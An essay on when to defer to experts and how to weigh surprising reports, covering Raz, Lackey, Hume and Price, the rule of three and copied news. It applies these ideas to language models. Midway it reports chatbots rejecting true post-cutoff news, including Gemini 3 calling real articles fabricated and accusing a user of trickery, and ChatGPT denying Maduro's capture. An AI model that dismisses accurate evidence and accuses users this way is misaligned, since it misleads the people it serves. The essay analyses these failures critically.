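A layperson can often tell which disagreements with an expert she is likely to be right about, but Raz rules this out by also assuming that "there is no other relevant information available". Suppose she rejects two of the expert's ten mistakes because they are absurd, and also rejects one correct answer that only sounds absurd. She then gets 991 right, one more than by always deferring. Lackey recommends policies of this kind, such as following an expert except when the claim is highly doubtful, and argues that they would work better than always deferring. That depends on how good the layperson's doubts are, because if she had rejected three correct answers instead of one,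 she would have got 989 right. When all mistakes are equally bad, overruling the expert helps only if she is right more than half the times she does it. If the mistakes she catches are catastrophic, overruling can help even if she is usually wrong to do it.

The track-record argument is strongest for people who have reason to distrust how they would weigh an authority's word. Lackey imagines that she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is good at it. Her judgement of how much weight to give the colleague might itself be sexist, so she would do better to take the colleague's word.

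### Four thousand pills an hour

Zagzebski considers a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life, which is more than one a second. Almost everyone agrees that the patient should refuse. Lackey argues that the pre-emption view can't explain why. A claim is outrageous only in light of other things the listener knows, and a patient who had set aside everything he knew about medicine would have no reason to think 4,000 was too many. In her own example, a pastor she regards as an authority on morality tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her evidence about women and men, she should believe him.

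She adds that pre-emption leaves people poorly prepared if their authority turns out to be a fraud. They will have gathered no evidence of their own for years, because they had no use for it. Members of a closed community may never discover the fraud, because they judge their leaders by beliefs they learned from those leaders.

Part of Lackey's objection is easy to answer. Setting a reason aside doesn't erase it from the mind, as Grundmann points out in *Preemptive Authority*. The patient can still have a strong impression that 4,000 is absurd, much as people still see an optical illusion after they know it is one. But if pre-emption holds, he can't use that impression as a reason to refuse.

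Zagzebski replies that pre-emption lasts only while the patient has reason to regard the physician as an authority. The patient trusts his belief that nobody should take so many pills more than his judgement that the physician is a good guide to his health. He therefore gives up that judgement, and the physician's word no longer replaces his own reasons.

This gives the right answer, but only by letting the patient use his background knowledge after all. The prescription is the only sign that the physician has malfunctioned, and the patient can recognise it as a malfunction only by comparing it with what he already believes about pills. Deciding which of two beliefs he trusts more is a form of weighing. Lackey objects that "follow an authority unless you have strong evidence against its authority" is exactly what a defender of weighing would recommend. Zagzebski's wider theory also seems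 to support weighing. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski 2017) holds that the only test of a belief is whether it survives reflection on everything else in the person's mind.

The reply would exclude background knowledge if the warning came from something else, such as the physician's slurred speech or another patient's name on the prescription, which the patient could notice without any opinion about doses. But a rule that allowed only such warnings would miss every error that looks normal, like the half-missing revenue records in Kaynar and colleagues' test.

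Grundmann defends pre-emption but agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails. He argues that if the expert's verdict reduces the weight of the layperson's reasons to zero, those reasons can't then count against the expert. He compares this to seeing widgets that look red after a trustworthy colleague has explained that a red light is shining on them. The red appearance, however vivid, is no evidence that the colleague was wrong.

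The comparison seems weak. Widgets under a red light can look red whatever their colour, so their appearance is little evidence of their colour. The patient's sense of absurdity is some evidence of a mistake, because 4,000 pills seems absurd to him and two does not. Grundmann accepts that experts can slip, but he wants independent evidence of the slip. Yet a physician who knows everything her patient knows and reasons perfectly can still write down the wrong number, and her patient may be able to see that mistake.

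Grundmann's own version of pre-emption is narrower. The expert's verdict replaces only those of the layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's field and that the expert has probably already considered, because using them again would count them twice. The layperson may still use logic, knowledge from other fields and what other experts think. In one of his examples, five friends share a restaurant bill of €242, and one calculates that each owes €450. The others can reject this without redoing the sum, because a share can't be larger than the whole bill. The patient can refuse the pills because he would have heard if doctors prescribed such quantities.

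That last reason looks a lot like ordinary background knowledge about medicine. Grundmann accepts that without it, in a community cut off from all other medical information, the patient could rationally believe the physician. He suggests that with a life at stake the patient might need a second opinion before acting, but says the same would apply to a prescription that sounded normal.

He does have a good reason to distrust the sense of absurdity, because people also feel it about truths. If someone tied a rope tightly around the equator and then made it 12 metres longer, it could hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. Most people expect almost no gap. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it. About 85% of people then refuse to switch to the remaining door, although switching raises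 their chance of winning from one third to two thirds. Someone who overruled mathematicians whenever they sounded absurd would do badly on such questions. But weighing their word doesn't require this, because a sensible person also considers how poor human intuitions about probability are.

Pre-emption survives mainly as a ban on small corrections. If a doctor prescribes 20 milligrams of a drug and the patient's hunch was 10, the patient would be foolish to compromise on 15, since the doctor has probably considered whatever lay behind the hunch. If the prescription reads 20 grams, the patient's knowledge matters much more, because the doctor probably never considered that figure. Elga (2006) suggests in *Reflection and Disagreement* that a person who completely defers to an adviser's judgement should believe what she expects the adviser would believe if the adviser had her extra evidence.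 A doctor who saw that her prescription said 20 grams would correct it.

### When handing over a decision pays

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deference mathematically. A person defers to an expert if, before hearing the expert's opinion, she would rather use the expert's probabilities than her own to pursue her goals, whatever decision she faces.

A more obvious definition of deference is copying the expert's opinion, so that someone who learns that the expert's probability of rain is 75% adopts 75% too. Philosophers call this principle Reflection. It fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that she is the best-informed forecaster. Anyone who assumes that she is must be 100% sure of it under that assumption, and so can't copy her 70%. A popular fix is to adopt the opinion the expert would have if she learned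 that she was the expert. But this allows deference to someone who is certain to give 80% probability to the wrong one of two answers.

Dorst and colleagues prove that their definition is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t:

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

Here E is the estimate of the person deferring. If she learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own must be at least t too. The condition is also equivalent to her expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own by every reasonable measure.

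*Local Trust*, a less technical account of the same work, gives an example where trust doesn't require copying. Alice forecasts rain with 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% confidence, and her listener starts at 40%. If the listener learns that Alice is at least 75% confident, the listener moves to 75%, as the condition requires. If the listener learns that Alice is exactly 75% confident, the listener moves only to 70%, because she thinks Alice is slightly overconfident at that level.

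Suppose someone offers the listener a bet that wins $10 if it rains and loses $27 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 73%, so on her own estimate of 40% she would decline and gain nothing. If she lets Alice decide, Alice will accept when she is 75% or 100% confident of rain, and the listener's expected gain each time Alice accepts is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 27, or $0.75. The listener would do better still to hear Alice's forecast and then decide for herself. She would accept only when Alice was certain and decline when Alice was 75% confident, because the chance of rain is then 70% and the expected result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 27, a loss of $1.10.

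This suggests an answer to the dispute between Raz and Lackey. Relying on a good expert's opinion is better than relying on one's own earlier opinion, but combining the two properly is at least as good as relying on either alone. Pre-emption is better for someone who would combine them badly.

Total Trust is also hard to satisfy, even for a source that is almost always right. Consider a price feed that is correct 99.9% of the time but occasionally multiplies a dividend by 100, and suppose that no real dividend is above 900. Someone who learns that the feed shows at least 1,000 should still put the true figure at 900 or less, so the condition fails. A program that always believed the feed would accept a bet that the dividend was at least 1,000, and it would lose every time. An investor could reasonably accept the feed's ordinary figures without relying on it for every decision. But to do this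 she has to know roughly how large dividends can be, and strict pre-emption would require her to set aside that kind of knowledge.

Unlike the layperson in these examples, a language model knows something about almost every field, so Grundmann's restriction would leave it more knowledge to use against an absurd report than a typical patient has. His worry about double counting also matters little when the source is a database or a file-reading program, which doesn't produce its output by weighing evidence. But on a specialised or recent figure, the model's own opinion may be no better than that of the layperson who was right 60% of the time. If it overruled its sources as carelessly as she did, it too would make 75 mistakes instead of 10.

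## How much one surprising report should change a belief

A report supports a claim if the source would be more likely to make that report when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The ratio of those two probabilities determines how strong the support is, and Bayes' rule uses that ratio to calculate how much the belief should change.

Suppose a price feed reports that a London company is paying a dividend of 5,150 pence a share, when an investor expected 51.5. Either 5,150 is correct, or the dividend is 51.5 and the feed has multiplied it by 100. If 5,150 is correct, the feed will report it with probability r, its reliability. If the dividend is really 51.5, the feed will report 5,150 only if it makes a mistake, which has probability 1 − r, and the mistake happens to be this one. Let ν(v|y) (ν is the Greek letter nu) stand for the chance that a source which errs says v when the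 truth is y. Here v is 5,150 and y is 51.5, so the chance of this false report is (1 − r) × ν(v|y). Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of v against y after the report = odds before × r / ((1 − r) × ν(v|y))

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log-odds of v against y rise by:

log(r / (1 − r)) − log ν(v|y)

In the rule given by Kawada and Kellis (2026) in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, the first term is the source's reliability in log-odds, which is about 6.9 for a source that is right 99.9% of the time. The second term, which they call "error surprise", adds a lot when the reported figure would be a strange mistake for this source to make, and nothing when the source always makes this mistake.

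The investor's prior doesn't appear in either term because it is already in the odds before the report. If she also lowers her estimate of the feed's reliability just because the figure is unlikely, she counts the same improbability twice. Kawada and Kellis found that language models often make the opposite mistake and give their own prior too little weight.

### A decimal slip

Suppose the feed is right 99.9% of the time, and one in ten of its errors would turn 51.5 into 5,150. A report of 5,150 then multiplies the odds that the true value is 5,150 rather than 51.5 by 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.1), or about 10,000. In natural log-odds, the feed's reliability adds 6.9 and the rarity of this particular error adds 2.3.

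Whether the investor should believe the reported figure depends on how likely she thought it was beforehand. If she thought the odds of 5,150 against 51.5 were 1 to 1,000, the report raises them to about 10 to 1, and she should be 91% confident in the figure. If she thought they were 1 to 100,000, the report raises them to only about 1 to 10. She should then be 9% confident in the figure and think the source has probably made a mistake, despite its 99.9% record.

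The result also depends heavily on how often the feed makes this particular slip:

| Share of errors that would produce the reported figure | Odds multiplied by | Confidence if prior odds were 1 to 1,000 | Confidence if prior odds were 1 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 999 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,990 | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99,900 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999 million | over 99.99% | 99.99% |

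One in ten is a plausible guess. Errors of scale or unit made up 11% of *Nikkei*'s corrections, but any single slip, such as a factor of exactly 100, would account for only some of those. The share could be much higher for London dividends on Yahoo, where a known fault confuses pounds with pence. If it were one in two, the investor who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 would end up 67% confident instead of 91%.

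If the investor considered 4,873 and 5,150 equally unlikely beforehand, she should find a report of 4,873 easier to believe. A misplaced decimal point can turn 51.5 into 5,150, but no common mistake would produce 4,873.

The rule compares the reported figure with one alternative at a time. To find the overall probability that the report is true, the investor would have to add up all the ways it could be false, weighting each alternative by its prior probability. In this example she was nearly certain of 51.5, so the other alternatives hardly matter.

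### Hume's miracles and Price's lottery

Eighteenth-century philosophers argued over this problem in debates about miracles. In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume argued that testimony is weaker evidence when the event it reports is unusual. He quoted a Roman saying, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato", who was famous for his honesty. Hume's maxim was that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. Someone who hears that a dead man has come back to life should therefore ask whether it is more likely that this happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken.

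Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, thinks Hume's maxim amounts to the truism that testimony must make a miracle more likely than not. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, reads it as a substantive rule that compares how improbable the event is with how improbable false testimony of that kind is. On this reading the maxim can be wrong, but it works perfectly for some questions. Millican's example is a yes-or-no test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. Suppose the test is right 99.9% of the time. Among a billion people, it would correctly identify 999 of the 1,000 who have the condition but also give a positive result to about a million who don't, so only about one in a thousand positive results would be true.

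The formula gives the same answer. A test with two possible results can be wrong in only one way, so ν is 1 and error surprise adds nothing. A positive result is therefore more likely true than false only if the condition is more common than the test's errors, as Hume's maxim requires.

Software that looks for fake citations in scientific papers has the same difficulty. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models on this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of the genuine citations and caught about half of the fake ones. But if 2% of citations are fake, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference, only about one in six of its flags would be correct.

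Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, thought Hume's argument was mistaken. He had prepared an essay on probability by his late friend Thomas Bayes for publication in 1763. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), Price wrote roughly half of the essay himself and took on the work partly to refute Hume. In 1767 he replied to Hume openly, imagining a newspaper that is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a death by lightning or the birth of triplets. Under Hume's maxim, readers should reject all nine reports because each event is rarer than a false newspaper story, but six of the nine are true.

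But this example assumes what it is meant to prove. If the newspaper is right about two-thirds of its uncommon stories, that figure already allows for how uncommon they are. Elsewhere in Price's argument, Millican notices a similar shift from the chance that a witness will report correctly to the chance that a given report is correct. An investor who knew what share of the feed's past hundredfold jumps were real could use that figure directly, but such jumps are usually too rare to leave a useful record, so she needs the formula.

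Price's other example, a lottery, is much harder to answer. Any particular result is extremely improbable before the draw, yet people rightly believe an ordinary report of it.

Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number from a lottery with a million tickets. It gets the number right 99.9% of the time, and when it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the 999,999 losing numbers. Before the draw, the odds against the printed number were 999,999 to 1. But if that number had lost, the newspaper could have printed it only by making a mistake and then picking it from the 999,999 losing numbers. That 1 in 999,999 chance cancels the odds against the number winning, so the odds that the report is true are 999 to 1, whatever the size of the lottery.

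Millican makes a similar point against Hume with the example of a newspaper reporting a draw that has four possible results. The newspaper's errors are divided among the three wrong results, so its report of a rare result can be credible even if that result is somewhat less likely than an error by the newspaper.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked through both kinds of case by 1814, in an essay that Earman reprints. In each example, the witness is wrong one time in ten and reports something that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening.

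| What the witness reports | Chance that a false report would take this form | Probability that the report is true |
|---|---|---|
| Number 79 came out of 1,000, and he has no stake in it | 1 in 999 | 90% |
| Number 79 came out of 1,000, and he gains if people believe it | 1 in 9 | 7.5% |
| The only white ball came out of an urn with 999 black ones | Certain | 0.9% |

The witness's reliability and the improbability of the event are the same in all three rows. Only the error pattern differs, and it changes the answer from 90% to below 1%. In the last row, when the ball is black, the only false report the witness can give is "white".

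Price partly understood this. He observed that people would readily believe that number 1,500 was the first drawn in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally likely. He also imagined that a group who had bet on a particular number would doubt a report that it had won if the reporter knew about the bet, but would believe a stranger who didn't. Price explained that in both cases the listener suspects a liar would choose that number.

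Price wrongly thought that an event's improbability couldn't affect the chance that an honest report of it was mistaken. He claimed that if a witness misperceives one time in ten, the odds that his report is true are 9 to 1, even when he reports drawing the only black ball from a heap with 99 white ones. But if the witness is equally likely to mistake either colour for the other, the probability is about 8%, because he would draw a white ball and think it black far more often than he would draw the black one.

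Hume was therefore right about questions with only one possible wrong answer, and Price was right about questions where errors are spread evenly over many wrong answers. Earman thinks a miracle story can resemble either, depending on its details. News stories vary in the same way. A typist who mistypes a lottery number could produce almost any other number. But a reporter who invents a story chooses something readers will find striking, as Relotius did when he made up a sign telling Mexicans to keep out. A striking detail therefore deserves more doubt than a lottery number from the same newspaper, even if the lottery number was far less likely beforehand.

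### Why one trust score per source is not enough

Millican points out that Hume and Price both assumed that a given kind of testimony has a fixed strength, whatever event it reports. He rejects this assumption, which is also built into software that gives each source a single trust score.

Kawada and Kellis show that a single score for a source is correct only when its errors are spread evenly over all the wrong answers. If the source is right with probability r and the question has n possible answers, its report then raises the log-odds of the reported answer against any other by log(r / (1 − r)) + log(n − 1). Even then, the score grows with n. A report from a source that is right 99.9% of the time multiplies the odds by 999 on a yes-or-no question and by about a billion on a question with a million possible answers.

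Real errors are rarely so evenly distributed, so a model should account for a source's usual mistakes as well as its reliability. The program that returned half of the revenue records could only make the total too low, assuming no record was negative. An agent with information about this fault should give less weight to a surprisingly low total than to a surprisingly high one. With a price feed, it should give the least weight to figures that differ from the expected ones by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000.

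Which mistakes are common also depends on who or what wrote the text. *Nikkei*'s corrections suggest that people make errors of scale that language models hardly ever make. If so, a figure a hundred times larger or smaller than expected is more likely to be a mistake in an article that a person typed than in a summary that a model wrote, unless the model copied the mistake from the article.

The rule can't protect a model from a false report that fits its prior, as the *Tribune*'s headline about Dewey fitted what its readers expected. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. If the model was already inclined to answer 137, the calculator's report would make it more confident in the wrong answer. To guard against this, the model would have to account for the tendency of both to make the same mistake.

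### When the prior is out of date

The most serious objection to relying on the rule is that the prior may be wrong. Hume discussed an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first reports of it. Hume thought the prince had reasoned correctly. Price told a similar story about a king of Siam and drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that experience of what always happens in one set of circumstances is no reason to expect the same once the circumstances change.

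A language model is in much the same position as the prince. Its training data stops at a cutoff date, but people go on using it for months or years afterwards. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and the model would not accept that the year was 2025. He showed it news articles and images from that year. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, it insisted that the material was fabricated and accused him of trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. Once it could go online, it accepted the date and apologised.

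The model's suspicion had some basis, since researchers do test models with invented documents, and these would look much like real news from a later year. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another case, in which the model's instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. Gemini 3 treated the date as being in the future and the newsletter it was editing as fiction, partly because it didn't recognize GPT-5 as a real model.

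Something similar happened in January 2026, when the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, WIRED magazine asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that the version WIRED used had a training cutoff of September 2024. When CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the capture, it searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that the main fault was in how the system decided when to search.

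ChatGPT hadn't read any news articles about Maduro's capture. It had only a user's question, which is much weaker evidence, so some doubt was reasonable, but a flat denial was not. Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT suggested the confusion might come from "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". This argument from error patterns is sensible in general, since false stories do tend to be sensational. But it can't justify a denial unless the event was also very unlikely, and ChatGPT's memory was a poor guide to how likely it was. Claude began with the same doubt. According to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, it answered that the event hadn't happened as of its cutoff, then searched and gave a correct summary.

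The formula shows how much the age of the prior matters. Suppose a model reads that Maduro has been captured, in an outlet that is right 99.9% of the time, and that one in ten of the outlet's errors about Maduro would be a false report of his capture. As with the dividend, the report multiplies the odds by about 10,000. If the model starts from its memory of September 2024, when Maduro was plainly still in power, it might put the odds of his capture at 1 to 100,000. The report would raise the probability to only about 9%, so the model would reject it.

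But the model should estimate the chance that someone has captured Maduro by now, and by January 2026 about 16 months had passed. If the chance of a capture was 1 in 1,000 each month, it was about 1.6% over that period, or odds of roughly 1 to 62. The same report should then leave the model more than 99% confident.

| What the model assumes about the date | Probability of a capture before the report | Confidence after the report |
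|---|---|---|
| It is certainly still September 2024 | 0.001% | 9% |
| There is a 5% chance that 16 months have passed | 0.08% | 89% |
| 16 months have certainly passed | 1.6% | 99% |

In the middle row, a 5% chance that the model's memory is 16 months old is enough to raise its belief in the event from 9% to 89%, so the model doesn't have to be sure of the date. That 5% chance makes the event 80 times more likely than it would be based on memory alone. When a prior is this extreme, the chance that it is badly wrong often matters more than its exact value.

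The report is also evidence about the date. In the middle row, the probability that 16 months have passed rises from 5% to 88%, so the model should believe the next piece of recent news much more readily. Gemini 3 instead rejected one article after another. It behaved as if it gave 2025 a probability of almost zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero.

Suspecting a forgery doesn't justify the denial either. Suppose the model knows that 16 months have passed but is only 90% confident that the document is genuine, because it may be part of a test. If one in ten false documents would report Maduro's capture, the model should still be 59% confident that it happened. That is too low to state the capture as fact, but the model has even less reason to say "That didn't happen."

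### How often models reject true news

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem more systematically in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They collected 3,995 true claims about events from 2024 and 2025, after the training cutoffs of all seven models. They kept only claims that the models got wrong from memory, then showed the models accurate evidence for them. Gemini 2.5 Flash still got 74% of the claims wrong, and Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, got 75% wrong. DeepSeek-v3 got 43% wrong and Llama3-8B only 3%.

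Llama3-8B did well on true news because it accepted almost any evidence, true or false. On older claims that it had judged correctly from memory, it gave up about 70% of its correct answers when the researchers showed it altered evidence, compared with about 30% for DeepSeek-v3.

Accurate evidence corrected about half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and Phi-4's mistakes on older claims, but only about a quarter of their mistakes on new events. This seems backwards, because models should rely least on memory when judging new events. The comparison is loose because the new claims were all true while the older ones were a mix of true and false, and models in the study tended to be more confident when rejecting claims than when accepting them. Both models are also fairly old, and newer ones may do better.

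Kim and colleagues tested some newer models as citation checkers, giving them only the citation itself. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. It apparently treated unfamiliar papers as nonexistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 12% and 7% of the more recent papers, about the same as for older ones. These two models had the latest training cutoffs in the main comparison, so they may have done better because they had seen more of the papers, although a further test suggested that this didn't fully explain Opus 4.7's result.

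Looking papers up didn't solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to databases of papers, it tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it. But each database covers only some papers, and the newest may not be in any of them. Whether a missing record is evidence of a fake depends on how likely a real paper would be to have one, and a real paper from last month might easily not.

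Reminding the models of their training cutoffs reduced the false accusations, mostly because the models declined to judge more often. That seems reasonable for a model that can rely only on its memory. Declining is less useful when the model has also read a reliable report, because by the formula the report should often be enough to decide the question.

To allow for the age of its memory, a model needs an estimate of that age, which is surprisingly hard to get. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated events and found that the cutoffs given by developers and by the models can be wrong by months or even years. One model can also have several partial cutoffs, because different stages of training add knowledge from different periods. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models indirectly by asking for the latest instance of recurring events. For example,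 a model that names PyeongChang as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021. A date in the model's instructions helps only if the model accepts it, and Gemini 3 did not.

How readily a model accepts a surprising report should also depend on whether the fact in question can change. Presidents, prices and the latest version of a product change often, so a model should readily accept a reliable source that contradicts its memory of them. But the first animal to orbit the Earth will always be Laika, so a model that reads "Albert II" can't attribute the discrepancy to a change since its training.

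Dividends fall in between. A company's dividend might double in two years but would hardly ever rise a hundredfold, so an old memory is still good evidence against 5,150. The main exception is a share consolidation, in which a company replaces, say, every hundred shares with one and the dividend per share rises to match. But the share price would then rise about a hundredfold too, so if it is still 819 pence, the feed is almost certainly wrong.

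## What a clean record and agreeing reports can show

To decide how far to believe a surprising report, a reader has to estimate the source's reliability, usually from its record. But catastrophic errors are so rare that the record often contains none. Surgeons have the same difficulty with a complication they have never seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that they use a simple formula called the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

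The derivation is short. If each report has the same small probability p of containing a catastrophic error, independently of the others, then all n reports will be clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The second line follows from taking natural logarithms, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

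After 1,000 clean reports, the upper limit is therefore 0.3%, which is high for an error that could ruin someone. A feed that multiplies one figure in 1,000 by 100 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 checks without an error. A checker would need about 300,000 clean reports to support a rate of one in 100,000. Collecting them would take more than 400 years at 60 a month, the pace Stray proposed for newspapers. A single catastrophic error along the way would raise the number needed to about 474,000.

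The limit is deliberately pessimistic and shouldn't serve as a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose an agent uses one figure from each of ten sources, each with 1,000 clean reports. Adding ten limits of 0.3% gives a limit of 3% on the risk that at least one figure is badly wrong. But if the sources are similar enough to pool, they have 10,000 clean reports in total, and the limit for all ten figures together is about 0.3%.

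### Ordinary cases and unusual ones

The rule of three assumes that every report has the same chance of being wrong. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of Yahoo's dividends, 990 American and ten from London, and finds no errors. The limit for that mixture is 0.3%. For London dividends alone, where most of the known errors occur, ten clean reports give a limit of 26% (the value of p at which (1 − p)^10 is 0.05). A sample with no London dividends would give no limit for them. A record contains mostly ordinary cases, because those come up most often, so it gives the least evidence about the unusual cases where a reader most needs help.

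The rule also assumes that errors are independent, which is false when they share a cause. Suppose an editor checks 1,000 stories by 20 reporters and finds no inventions. A dishonest reporter invents material in many stories, so for this kind of failure the sample is the 20 reporters, and the upper limit on the share who invent things is 14%. This limit also assumes that the checks would have caught a fabricator, but *Der Spiegel*'s checks did not catch Relotius.

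### When more agreement means less confidence

Records are almost never long enough to rule out rare disasters, so a reader might instead check whether several sources agree. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary Roman pot to show how agreement can mislead.

Archaeologists dig up a pot in Britain and think it equally likely to be British or Italian. A laboratory test for a trace element found in British clay is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element themselves. These contaminated pots test positive 90% of the time, and half of them are Italian.

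There are four ways to get n positive results in a row:

- The pot is British and uncontaminated: 0.495 × 0.7^n
- The pot is Italian and uncontaminated: 0.495 × 0.3^n
- The pot is British and contaminated: 0.005 × 0.9^n
- The pot is Italian and contaminated: 0.005 × 0.9^n

The probability that the pot is British is the sum of the two British terms divided by the sum of all four. After five positive tests, the British terms add up to 0.0861 and the Italian ones to 0.0042, which gives 95.4%.

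| Positive tests in a row | Probability that the pot is British | The same, if contamination were impossible | Probability that the pot is contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 70% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 95.4% | 98.6% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 99.98% | 20% |
| 20 | 62.3% | over 99.9999% | 75% |
| 50 | 50.0% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9% |

Confidence is highest after five tests and then falls. An uncontaminated British pot would test positive 20 times in a row only about once in 1,250 attempts, while a contaminated pot would do so about once in eight. Contamination is very unlikely at first, but after 20 positives it is the most likely explanation, and a contaminated pot could have come from either country.

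A few negative results would raise the archaeologists' confidence. If 14 of the 20 tests were positive and six negative, they could be 99.8% confident that the pot was British, because a contaminated pot would hardly ever give six negatives.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same calculation to police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment with mock witnesses. These witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time when he was present. When he was absent, 80% of them picked somebody, so an innocent suspect in a line-up of six would be chosen about 13% of the time. Suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that 90% of witnesses then choose him whether or not he is guilty. If the chance of guilt starts at 50%, three unanimous witnesses raise it to 93.8%, the highest it can get with any number of unanimous witnesses. With ten, it falls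 to 59%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 were biased, ten unanimous witnesses would be weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues also think their model justifies a rule in ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. The Talmud's reason is instead that judges had to wait until the next day in case they thought of something in the defendant's favour.

### What the result depends on

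These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that a failure affects every test of the pot, or every witness, at once. If contamination affected each test separately, it would only make each test slightly less accurate, and more tests would always help.

Another assumption is that a positive test on a contaminated pot reveals nothing about where the pot came from. If 80% of contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 80% instead of 50%. If the test still worked a little on contaminated pots, confidence would fall for a while and then climb back towards 100% as the archaeologists collected enough results to make up for the test's weakness.

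The model also assumes that contamination produces positive tests more often than British origin does. Contaminated pots test positive 90% of the time, and uncontaminated British pots do so 70% of the time. If contaminated pots tested positive only half the time, a run of 20 positives would be evidence against contamination.

This last assumption usually fails for highly reliable sources. Ten good reference works will nearly always agree on a country's capital because they are all right, so their agreement is no reason for suspicion. The possibility that they share an error limits how confident a reader can become, but further agreement still doesn't count against the claim.

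Gunn and colleagues give an example from cryptography. A computer can test whether a number is prime by running a randomised test many times, and each run has at most a one in four chance of passing a number that isn't prime. Cryptographers repeat the test until the chance of a mistake is below 2^−128. But if the program stays in memory for a month, a memory error has a chance of about 2.6 × 10^−13 of making it pass every number. After about 21 runs, that risk is as large as the risk that a number that isn't prime has passed every run by chance, and further runs barely reduce the total. The real risk is more than 2^80 times the cryptographers' target.

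### Copies that look like confirmation

Documents that copy one wire story or database also repeat its errors. Suppose the investor starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 that the dividend is 5,150 pence rather than 51.5, then finds 5,150 on three websites. If each site is as reliable as the price feed and as prone to this slip, one report again multiplies the odds by about 10,000. She should multiply by 10,000 three times if the sites collected their data separately, but only once if they all copied one feed.

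| Chance that all three sites copy one feed | Confidence in the 5,150 figure |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99999% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| Certain | 9% |

With a 1% chance of copying, the odds in favour of 5,150 are ten to one, down from about ten million to one. Finding a fourth and fifth website with the same figure would hardly help, because they might have copied the feed too. The investor would learn more by finding out where the sites get their data.

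Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out the originals of many copies. Of the 150 matched pairs they examined, 52 used the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated material such as columns, eight reproduced the same press release, and one was an article that one outlet had republished from the other. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages.

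A reader can often recognise a copied report by an agency credit, a shared owner, identical quotations or a publication time a few hours after the original. Shared mistakes are especially good evidence of copying, because sources that err independently usually make different mistakes. If two websites both give the correct figure of 51.5 for a dividend, each may have looked it up, but if both give 4,873, they almost certainly got it from the same place. The same applies if both misspell a name in the same way, or if two databases have gaps in the same rows.

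Software can find copies by comparing the wording. The detector that Metales and colleagues used looks for shared runs of five words. It recognised 92% of reprints that were missing their agency credit, first line and last few paragraphs, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had paraphrased.

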